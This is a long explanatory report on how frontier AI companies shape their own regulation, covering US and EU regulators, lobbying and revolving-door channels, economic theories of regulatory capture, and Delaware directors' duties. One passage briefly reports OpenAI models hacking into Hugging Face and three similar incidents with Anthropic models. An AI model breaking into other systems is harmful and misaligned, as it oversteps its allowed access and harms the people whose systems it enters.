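# Frontier AI companies and their regulators: how developers influence AI rules and what they owe beyond their shareholders

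## The companies, the regulators and the channels between them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. A general-purpose model can write software, summarize a contract or tutor a student without separate training for each task. The best-known developers are American: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, and xAI, founded by Elon Musk and now part of SpaceX. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai also train highly capable models, though they deal mostly with the Chinese government. Nvidia, which sells the chips, and Microsoft, which rents out computing power and trains its own models, often attend the same meetings as the developers.

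Frontier AI companies help write the rules that will bind them. Governments have practical reasons to let them, but this also gives the companies a chance to shape the rules in their own favor.

The frontier moves, so lawmakers need a way to define it. California's law sets a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used in training. The European Union presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10²⁵, a tenth of California's threshold. Under a US presidential order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, based on classified tests. Outsiders can estimate how much computation went into a model, but they cannot check a classified benchmark.

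### The public bodies and their powers

| Body | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Pass statutes, including ones that displace state law (preemption); fund agencies; subpoena companies | Has passed no general law on frontier models |
| US Commerce Department | License exports, which since June 2026 has included certain AI models | Has no general power to approve models before release |
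| CAISI, a testing center inside Commerce | Evaluate models under voluntary agreements; help industry write voluntary standards | Cannot compel access or block a release |
| Federal Trade Commission | Investigate and sue over unfair or deceptive business practices, which can include broken public promises | Cannot license models |
| State legislatures | Pass state laws; California's already binds frontier developers, and New York's takes effect in January 2027 | Congress can override them |
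| State attorneys general | Enforce those laws and consumer protection law; supervise charities, including OpenAI's nonprofit foundation | Need a state law to act under |
| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | Demand information and evaluate models; the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Covers only models on the EU market |
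| UK AI Security Institute | Test models by agreement and publish research | Has no statutory powers |

CAISI needs more explanation than the others because its staff handle the models themselves. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department recast it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In fall 2026, as federal agencies replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on President Trump's orders, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This report uses CAISI because nearly all of the center's record predates that change.

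The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out an odd mix of official duties. The center evaluates models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. It is also industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. An agency could do all of this honestly, but the same small staff tests the companies' products and argues against foreign rules that would bind the companies.

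The center is small. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of November 8. One director lasted only days in April 2026 and the next a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the White House had become the center's informal boss. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move there. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials, but both suggest that the center is moving closer to the White House. Some critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence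 and money.

### How industry input reaches officials

Companies reach these bodies through nine main channels. The public can see some of them far better than others.

Testimony is the most open of these channels. A congressional committee questions an invited witness at a hearing that anyone can usually watch, and later publishes the transcript. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used a Senate hearing in May 2023 to propose a federal agency that would license the most powerful models.

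A US agency that is planning a rule or policy often publishes a request for information, and anyone may submit a written comment. Agencies usually post these comments, so readers can compare a company's comment with its executives' speeches. It is much harder to find out which comment changed an official's mind.

Closed meetings leave less of a public record. The standard example is the Senate's AI Insight Forums, nine meetings that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer organized in fall 2023 to build agreement on AI legislation and teach senators about the technology. Invitees to the first, on September 13, included Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, as well as union leaders and the head of a civil rights coalition. The second, in October, focused on innovation and had 21 invitees, including the venture capitalists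 Marc Andreessen and John Doerr.

Because the sessions were closed, the public had to rely on what participants chose to disclose. After the first session, Musk reported an "overwhelming consensus" for regulation. As far as outsiders could tell, the participants agreed that Congress should regulate AI but should not hurry. That position is easy to agree to because it commits nobody to a particular rule.

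In August 2026 the White House held a meeting that was more closed than the 2023 conversation, because outsiders were also denied the text that came out of it. Officials took OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies through a draft framework for vetting models before release, which the administration had no plans to publish (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Two days later Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement.

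Lobbying is better documented, because federal law requires lobbyists to register and report every quarter who paid them, how much, and which bills or subjects they raised. The filings do not have to state the client's position, which is usually what one wants to know. OpenAI and Anthropic each reached a new high in federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026).

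Money also goes into elections, mostly through super PACs. These are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. A super PAC must name its donors, but some nonprofit groups that spend on politics don't have to. When one of these groups gives to a super PAC, the super PAC can name the group without naming the original donor.

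People, as well as money, move between AI companies and governments. Some work for a government on secondment, meaning on loan from another employer, but more often they change jobs. The clearest recent case is Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). OpenAI hired him in June 2026 to lead a new policy team (Dina, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, 2026). Eastmoney's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), a Chinese news report, counted at least three former Trump officials whom OpenAI had hired by October, and at least two at Anthropic, one of them on the board.

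Democrats also move from government into the AI industry, and Beaty (2026) keeps a running list in *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*. Some people go from industry into government. For example, Paul Christiano, who once ran a safety research team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor in 2024.

These moves are mostly public, since employers like to announce them, but it is less clear what they prove. The Revolving Door Project, which publishes Beaty's list, is a campaign group that opposes such hiring, and the list leaves out officials who stayed in government. Ball's new job came eleven months after the Action Plan, but that timing alone is not evidence of a bargain. A company might hire a former official for contacts, for knowledge of how agencies work, or for ideas it already liked. Whatever the reason for a hire, there is still a concern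 that officials in office can see where the good jobs are and may act with those jobs in mind.

Much of the detail in AI rules is written outside legislatures. Companies send engineers to the technical committees that draft standards, partly because few other people have the expertise or an employer willing to pay for their time. The public can get the finished standards, sometimes for a fee, but mostly can't see the arguments that shaped them. The EU used a more open process for its code of practice on general-purpose AI, which tells developers how they can comply with the AI Act. Independent experts published successive drafts, and companies, academics and civil society groups commented on them. Developers also had their own workshops.

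Companies also make voluntary commitments, which are public pledges to a government that carry no legal penalty of their own if a company breaks them. The two sides normally negotiate in private and publish the text. On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed one such accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The companies already took some of these steps in some form or had promised them before, so the accord may have changed less than it appeared to.

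Model testing is a channel of influence because it shapes what officials think the models can do, and the developer supplies both the model and the access. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first US testing agreements in August 2024, as MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* recounts. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with safeguards weakened or removed so that testers can see the underlying abilities.

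The public now sees less of this work. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeated a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports. The pause was not total, at least for foreign models, since the center's site carries an assessment of a Z.ai model that came out on June 16.

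### Why governments need the companies' knowledge

A government that wants to know what an unreleased AI model can do has to ask the company that trained it, whereas a car-safety agency can buy a car and crash-test it. The company holds the training data, the results of its internal tests, the version of the model without safeguards and the logs of what went wrong.

This dependence affected US policy in 2026. In April Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of its model Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit security flaws in software. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), Anthropic's disclosure about its own product alarmed officials who had until then wanted as little regulation as possible, and helped turn the White House towards some safety measures. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had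 hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Forlini notes that Anthropic later confirmed three such incidents involving its own models.

Developers tend to combine facts about what a model can do with advice about what sort of rule would be sensible. A government that needs the facts could require them by law, with penalties for false statements, and take its advice from a wider range of people. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, leans toward this approach. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" in place of verifiable evidence.

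### Two open questions

An executive who calls for regulation may sincerely believe that the technology is dangerous, but the same request could also serve regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Speeches look the same in both cases. A company's conduct on specific proposals is better evidence, though it can also be hard to interpret. For example, ABC News reported that OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. OpenAI appears to be asking for a stronger examiner, but CAISI cannot stop a release.

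The other question is whom developers answer to besides their shareholders. Directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders, but the people a frontier model might harm are mostly not stockholders. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research center on the internet and society, made this complaint about the September accord, telling Rugaber and colleagues that the American people bear the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. Statutes, company law, charity law and the companies' own promises each give outsiders some claim on a developer, but how strong each claim is depends on who can enforce it.

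### Timeline

- May 2023: Sam Altman asks a Senate subcommittee for a federal agency to license powerful models.
- July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House.
- September 2023: Senators and technology executives meet at the first AI Insight Forum.
- August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic sign the first US agreements on model testing.
- July 2025: The Senate votes 99–1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.
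- August 2025: The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- September 2025: California's governor, who vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, signs a frontier AI law, SB 53.
- June 2026: Trump orders a voluntary system of government review before frontier models go on release.
- September 2026: Trump and six technology companies sign the "morally binding" accord.
- November 2026: Former officials say that CAISI staff have been reporting informally to the White House.

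## Why a company might ask to be regulated: the economic theory

Economists have asked since at least the 1970s why companies so often want the regulation that ought to restrain them. Some explain that the company is seeking an advantage, and others that it would like to behave well but can't afford to do so alone. These theories are useful mainly for what they imply about how the company will act later.

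### Regulation as something an industry acquires

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it mostly works for their benefit. This is the best-known version of the suspicious view of why companies seek regulation. Many economists at the time assumed instead that governments regulate to protect the public. Stigler treated burdensome rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, as exceptions.

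A government can coerce people, which no company may do. Stigler listed four ways for an industry to profit from that power: cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures that hold back substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and government help in fixing prices. American oil refiners had import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. Stigler's explanation for why the industry had quotas instead of cash was that existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every newcomer. He concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. For example, he noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

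Voters put up with rules that favor an industry because each voter loses only a little. An oil quota costs each voter too little money to be worth the time it takes to study, while the industry that gains from it will work to unseat a legislator who refuses to support it.

Stigler's own evidence was mixed. He found that in the early 1930s states set looser weight limits for trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railroads ran mostly long hauls and so faced less competition from trucks. These factors accounted for about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. His results on the licensing of 11 occupations were weaker, and he admitted they were "not robust". An admiring anniversary essay in ProMarket lists first among the article's weaknesses that Stigler "overclaims".

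Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, although scholars now cite it as the source of the idea. Those scholars also tend to pass over the limits he described. He thought that small companies have more influence in politics than in the market, and his figures for oil import quotas support this. The smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8%. If the same holds for AI, legislators may exempt startups from a law that a large developer requested in the hope of burdening them.

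### Raising rivals' costs

A company can profit by raising its rivals' costs, even if those rivals stay in business. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, gave the first formal model of this idea. They compared it with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its rivals close and then hopes to recover the money. Rivals with higher costs tend to produce less and charge more, so the company can start to profit at once. It may even accept higher costs of its own, as long as the price it can charge rises by more. One way to raise rivals' costs is to lobby for an expensive rule.

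In *Raising rivals fixed costs*, Hviid and Olczak note that the early theory dealt with variable costs, which rise with each unit a company sells. Much of the cost of complying with an AI safety law would probably be fixed, because a company needs a safety framework, a reporting system and some lawyers however many customers it has. A fixed cost gives rivals that stay in business little reason to change their prices, so it helps a large company mainly by causing rivals to close or discouraging new ones from starting.

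In this invented example, a law costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, and 20% for one with revenue of $50 million. The smaller developer had been making a profit of $5 million a year, so it now loses $5 million a year and closes.

The large developer has still paid $10 million, and whether it gains depends on how many of the small company's customers it wins. Suppose the developer keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar of sales after running costs. If it wins half of the closed company's $50 million in sales, it earns an extra $15 million, for a net gain of $5 million. If it wins only a fifth, it earns an extra $6 million, for a net loss of $4 million. It needs to win a third to break even. If legislators exempt small companies, the large developer pays its $10 million and gets no advantage over them.

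Something like this happens in other industries. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes the economist Sam Peltzman's observations that large drug companies handle the cost of safety and effectiveness trials far better than small innovators do, and that the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to exit. Peltzman allowed that such rules may still do more good than harm, even if they favor incumbents.

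### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, extended the theory to include people who want a rule for moral reasons. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he used the example of laws that ban liquor sales on Sundays. Baptists support the ban on principle. Bootleggers quietly support it too, because it removes their legal competition for one day a week. The Baptists give politicians an argument they can repeat in public, and the bootleggers give them money. The two groups don't have to meet or like each other.

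The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It grants that many of the advocates are sincere and that companies allied with them may share their worries. But it argues for suspicion because incumbents face so much competition that they might well want the state to slow their rivals down. By its account, five or six companies have taken turns leading the field, another ten are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023.

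That is evidence of a motive but not of conduct. Whether a rule helps an incumbent also depends on which competitors it would reach. R Street cites DeepSeek as evidence that newcomers can still enter the market, but American officials would find a safety law much harder to enforce against a Chinese developer. By supporting such a law, an American incumbent might therefore raise its own costs more than those of a rival it fears.

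### Influence through information

Companies also influence rules by giving officials information. The standard model of persuasion between parties with different interests is Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) shows that when an informed sender can say anything without penalty and the messages can't be checked, a message can convey more information the closer the two sides' interests are. If an official knows that a developer would call its model safe whatever the tests showed, the official learns nothing from the claim. The official learns more when a false statement would hurt the company, or when the company supports something it would rather avoid.

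The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a different problem, which she called information capture, in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). An industry gains control of a decision through the volume of information around it and the work needed to process it. US agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and a court may throw out the rule if they ignore a serious one. The law sets almost no limit on how much anyone can send, so companies send large amounts of technical material, which the agency has to work through and which small public interest groups can't afford to answer.

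This can happen without bad faith. A company's lawyers have good reason to put every argument into the record, because a court may later refuse to hear one the company left out. With frontier AI, the public can also suffer from too little information, since developers choose which facts to volunteer.

### The race argument

Economic theory can also explain why a company might sincerely ask to be regulated. Suppose two companies, A and B, are racing to sell the best model, and each can either spend fully on safety or cut that spending to move faster. The table gives their profits in invented units, again only as an illustration.

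| | B spends fully | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| A spends fully | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 12 |
| A cuts | A 12, B 4 | A 6, B 6 |

If B spends fully, A earns 12 by cutting its spending and 10 by spending fully. If B cuts, A earns 6 by cutting and 4 by spending fully. So A cuts either way, and so does B. Accidents and lost trust then hurt them both, and they earn 6 each instead of the 10 each they could have earned by spending fully.

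Now suppose a law takes 5 from any company that cuts. If B spends fully, A earns 7 by cutting and 10 by spending fully. If B cuts, A earns 1 by cutting and 4 by spending fully. Both companies therefore spend fully, and each earns 10. Any penalty above 2 would be enough if companies were certain to pay it, but if inspectors catch only one violation in four, the fine must exceed 8. A law that binds only A would leave it with 4 while B collected 12, so A should welcome a law that covers both companies and oppose one that covers only itself.

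An executive at A might ask for this law out of fear for the public, a wish for higher profits, or both. The request serves the company's interest, but that alone does not make it insincere. Nor is A necessarily hypocritical if it keeps cutting until the law takes effect, though its model could harm people in the meantime.

The game depends heavily on the assumption that the companies bear a good part of the cost of accidents. If strangers bear nearly all of it, the two companies might earn 11 each when both cut back on safety. The law would then leave each company 1 worse off, and a company that cared only about profit would not ask for it. A company that asked anyway would be giving better evidence of concern about safety, unless it expected some other advantage.

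Some formal work supports the idea that a binding rule can help those it binds. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modeled a company that creates a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In their model, suitable standards for both companies acted as a commitment device and improved safety and performance compared with no regulation. Weak rules on the specialist alone could backfire. The two companies are supply-chain partners, not rivals, so the result doesn't show that competing developers are in the kind of race described above.

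A company can also use the race argument to oppose regulation. If the dangerous competitor is in China, outside the reach of the law, the company can argue that any rule at home only helps that competitor. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the resulting policy, in which governments remove safeguards for fear of losing the race, the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri replies that a race without safeguards endangers everyone in it, including the winner. Both sides describe the game with the same payoff table, but they disagree about whether anyone can write a rule that covers both players.

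### Four predictions

The theories differ in what they predict a company will do once there is a rule to argue about.

A developer that wants to raise its rivals' costs needs the rule to cover smaller companies, preferably with the same fixed duties for everyone, while a developer worried about a race mainly needs it to cover the other leading developers and can accept exemptions for startups. A company's own requests are better evidence of its motive than the final law, because legislators may exempt small companies regardless of what the large ones want.

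A company's support for a rule is more convincing if the company would have to change its behavior to comply. A developer that endorses a duty it already performs gives up very little, while a rival that does not yet perform it may have to pay a lot. Even so, the compliance-cost example shows that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, so one has to weigh the cost against any likely gain.

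Requests for preemption or a liability shield should also help distinguish the motives, though preemption is harder to interpret. The race argument gives a company an honest reason to prefer one national law, since a state law might not cover some of its competitors. The test is whether the federal law would replace the state laws with a real standard. A liability shield changes incentives more directly. Lawsuits are part of what makes cutting safety expensive, so a shield makes cutting it more attractive unless the company accepts another enforceable duty in return.

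Finally, a company that sincerely wants regulation should be able to support a specific bill, with its definitions, deadlines and penalties. General support for "sensible regulation" doesn't commit it to any of these. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* emphasizes this contrast, arguing that large parts of the industry welcomed voluntary safety work and then fought California's SB 1047. But a sincere company can object to a badly drafted bill, so it helps to look at which amendments it proposes and whether it supports the bill after getting them.

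### What it takes to prove capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss count regulation as captured only if the industry deliberately steers it through its own actions, and does so consistently or repeatedly. People often use a looser standard, inferring capture from the fact that an industry lobbied and then did well.

To prove it under their standard, an analyst has to do three things:

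- Say what the public interest required, in terms specific enough that evidence could prove the analyst wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
- Show that the industry meant to cause this move and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

For frontier AI, the first step is hard because people who agree on the facts about a model may still disagree about how much risk is worth taking. The last step is also hard, because an official may have agreed with the company before it lobbied, in which case the lobbying changed nothing.

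Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a different regulator, from weak capture, where industry influence makes a rule worse but the rule still does some good. Weak capture is therefore a reason to repair a rule rather than abolish it.

Capture can also mean too little regulation. Stigler wrote mostly about industries that used the state to keep competitors out, but in what Carpenter calls "corrosive capture", an industry weakens a rule, deprives the agency that enforces it of resources, or prevents the rule from existing. The policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) worried mainly about such outcomes. A developer that wanted one might praise regulation in general and concentrate on removing the penalties.

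Researchers who look for capture in AI policy often use a looser test. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* lists 27 patterns of corporate influence. It reports 249 cases that fit them in 100 news articles published around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act or three international AI summits. The list is a useful guide to the methods companies use, but the study cannot show how often they worked, and its count partly reflects what journalists chose to write about.

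### The argument over AI safety rules

*AI safety and regulatory capture* (Metcalf, 2025) urges caution about safety rules in particular, arguing that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, that captured rules would cause a variety of harms and injustices, and that few writers have examined the problem in detail. The risk seems real because the subject is technical, a handful of companies hold most of the expertise, and the possible harms are frightening enough to justify almost any burden. But Metcalf defines capture as powerful organizations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly, which leaves little room for an industry that gets rich because nobody regulates it. A reader who started from this definition would look hard at a licensing law but might never ask who benefited from its defeat.

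Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, have the opposite worry. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu's idea that technology can reduce the burden of law on a company by helping it avoid existing rules or by changing future ones. To avoid existing rules, for example, a company might train on synthetic data, which another model has generated, and argue that privacy law doesn't apply because the data describe no real person. Yew and Judge argue that safety testing can influence future rules. Developers present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments, but also describe the science of testing as too "nascent" for binding law, a word for which Yew and Judge cite both OpenAI and Anthropic. They compare the effect to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that a larger fire has nothing left to burn.

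They do not claim that the tests are useless or that the companies are necessarily insincere. The two statements about testing are also more compatible than they look, because a developer can reasonably use an imperfect test to decide when to add safeguards and still think it a mistake to write that test into law. The argument is more suspicious if the same developer opposes laws that don't depend on any particular test, such as a duty to publish its methods or report accidents. The argument should also weaken as the science matures, and a company that keeps calling the science nascent for years should be able to say what evidence would change its mind.

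In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, whom OpenAI later hired, used the economics of capture to argue against a single central regulator. He accepted that regulators tend to defer to companies that know more than they do, often without any corruption. But he worried more about everyone else who might lobby such a body. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies all stand to lose from AI, and a regulator with power over every model would give them one place to lobby to slow it down.

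Ball also writes that in recent decades technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors. If he is right, that counts against the theory of raising rivals' costs, at least for this industry. But his support for the claim is thin. He cites an article on how Amazon grew by working around antitrust law, which covers one company and a different kind of law.

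His alternative is a market in regulation. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards, and developers could choose whether to join one. Each body would audit its members every year. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort claims, meaning civil suits for injury or loss, when a customer misuses their models. Reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers would lose this protection. To stop developers from all choosing the most lenient body, the commission could revoke that body's license, which would end the protection for all its members.

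Ball took much of this from earlier work by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, and he discloses that Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the plan would cover. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) criticized voluntary schemes, saying these left most of the power with companies that have a conflict of interest.

Ball's design shares some of that weakness, because a developer still picks its own examiner. Yew and Judge mention the rating agencies that gave good grades to the bonds of the banks that hired them. The threat of losing its license might deter an examiner from such leniency, but if most developers had joined one body, revoking its license would strip protection from most of the industry at once, and the commission might not dare. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models a market of private regulators, warns the government against paying them only when they catch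 unsafe behavior. It recommends paying them by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found.

Developers would presumably like the liability protection best, but another critic of AI-specific regulation would keep the lawsuits. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws written for a new technology are prone to capture and entrench incumbents, and that courts can mostly manage with general law, including tort. Ball thinks judges and juries would end up writing technical standards with no expertise, and that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months. Both distrust a specialized regulator. A developer that shares their distrust still has to say whether it would accept the lawsuits, and we learn more from its answer than from its opinion of regulators.

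### What the theory leaves to the data

Small changes in the numbers reverse the conclusions of both examples. Theory can't supply the real numbers, so someone has to find out what compliance costs, which competitors a rule would cover, and how much of the damage from an accident a developer would have to pay for.

It is also hard to know what officials would have done without the lobbying. Comparing successive drafts with the companies' letters can show which requests made it into the text, although an official may have had the same idea independently. The companies' intent is even harder to establish, because outsiders rarely see the internal emails that would help unless a lawsuit or an investigation makes them public.

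## What company law lets directors do for the public

OpenAI, Anthropic and most other large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law gives directors a lot of room to act for the public but seldom requires them to. If stockholders sued directors for backing a costly safety rule, the suit would very probably fail. The law would protect directors equally if they decided to fight the rule.

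### Care, loyalty and business judgment

Directors manage other people's money, so they owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation's benefit rather than their own. Most large Delaware companies have a charter clause that spares directors from paying damages for mere carelessness, so a stockholder suing them for damages usually has to prove disloyalty or bad faith.

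Under the business judgment rule, judges also start from a presumption in the directors' favor. *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* (Helleringer and Möslein, 2025) quotes a 1924 Delaware case that credited directors with "a bona fide regard" for the corporation's interests. The judge will not ask whether a decision was a good one unless a stockholder can show that the directors had a personal stake, failed to inform themselves or acted in bad faith.

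This lets directors make decisions that benefit the public as long as someone can give a business reason for them. In the 1960s a stockholder of the Chicago Cubs sued because the team's president, Philip Wrigley, refused to install lights for night games, allegedly out of concern for the neighborhood. An Illinois appeals court dismissed the suit in 1968 and itself suggested that if the neighborhood declined, fewer fans might come and the ballpark might lose value.

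The closest precedent for a fight over an AI bill involves Disney, which in 2022 publicly opposed a Florida bill limiting what schools could teach about sexual orientation and gender identity. The company had kept quiet until employees and creative partners objected, and its board held a special meeting on the question, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Disney*. Duane Morris' *Court of Chancery* (2023) recounts that a stockholder then demanded internal records, alleging that Florida had responded with legislation that cost the company profit and value. The Delaware court refused the demand, and Sullivan & Cromwell (2023) note that the judge treated speaking or staying silent on public policy as a business judgment. Because a demand for records has to meet only "the lowest standard of proof" in Delaware law (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2023), a stockholder who can't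 meet it has little hope of winning damages.

### How far stockholder value binds

Delaware's standard for ordinary corporations still sounds strict. Directors must try to maximize the corporation's long-term value for stockholders, and may consider other people "only instrumentally to advance that end", in the words of a court decision quoted in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026). People who think the law compels companies to put profit first usually cite three cases.

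The oldest case is *Dodge v. Ford*. In 1916 Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends, although his company had a surplus of more than $100 million. He said he wanted to spread the benefits of industry to more people. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the stock, sued. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But the court also let Ford go ahead with a huge new factory, reasoning that judges are not business experts.

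The founders of Craigslist adopted a takeover defense, partly to protect the site's culture of community service after they were gone. eBay, which owned 28% of the company, challenged the defense in court. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware court struck it down, holding that directors who choose a for-profit corporation can't openly adopt a policy of not maximizing its value for stockholders.

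*Revlon* (1986) sets a stricter rule that applies only once a board has decided to sell control of the company. The board must then get stockholders the best price they can reasonably expect.

Outside a sale, these cases rarely constrain directors. Ford and the Craigslist founders nearly admitted that they were not acting for stockholders, and a well-advised board wouldn't do that. They were also controlling stockholders in disputes with minority stockholders, which gave the courts another reason to intervene. Greco and Guarnera point out that even in a sale, Delaware has since 2025 offered directors a safe harbor if a disinterested majority or committee approves the deal in good faith and without gross negligence.

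Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, draw on work by the legal scholar Einer Elhauge to argue that, in practice, managers of an ordinary company can get away with sacrificing profit for the public if the sacrifice is "modest, subtle, or occasional". Directors may still feel bound to do more for stockholders than a court would require, because stockholders elect them and often pay them in stock.

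### Lawbreaking that pays

Directors may not, however, knowingly run the company illegally, even if they expect the profits to exceed the fines. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," a Delaware judge wrote in a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company with a long record of safety violations. An explosion at one of Massey's mines had killed 29 people the year before.

This changes the race between two developers described earlier, in which each company would cut its safety spending whenever the expected fine was less than the gain. Directors are not allowed to make that calculation about obeying a statute. Complying with a safety duty is a business judgment until the duty becomes law. After that, directors who deliberately ignore it breach their duty of loyalty, and the charter clause on carelessness does not protect them. A statute with small fines can therefore influence a board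 more than the fines alone would, if its terms are clear. Directors may still act on a reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, and they may lobby to repeal it.

### The duty to watch for danger

Directors can also breach their duty by failing to oversee the company. This duty comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million to settle claims over illegal payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors must make a good-faith attempt to set up a system that informs them whether the company is obeying the law. Plaintiffs rarely win these cases. They must prove bad faith by showing either that oversight failed in a sustained or systematic way or that directors consciously ignored red flags (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026).

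The Delaware Supreme Court made the duty more demanding in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), in an opinion by Chief Justice Leo Strine. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, inspectors had found problems at the company's plants for years, and the company had ten positive tests for listeria in 2014. The board's minutes for that year recorded none of this, only a report that an outside sanitation audit "went well".

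The court let the case proceed because the complaint alleged that the board had made no effort to oversee food safety. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject, and no rule requiring managers to bring safety reports to the directors. Blue Bell answered that it had followed food safety regulations. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) notes that the court found this insufficient, since the company's nominal compliance did not mean that the board was monitoring food safety.

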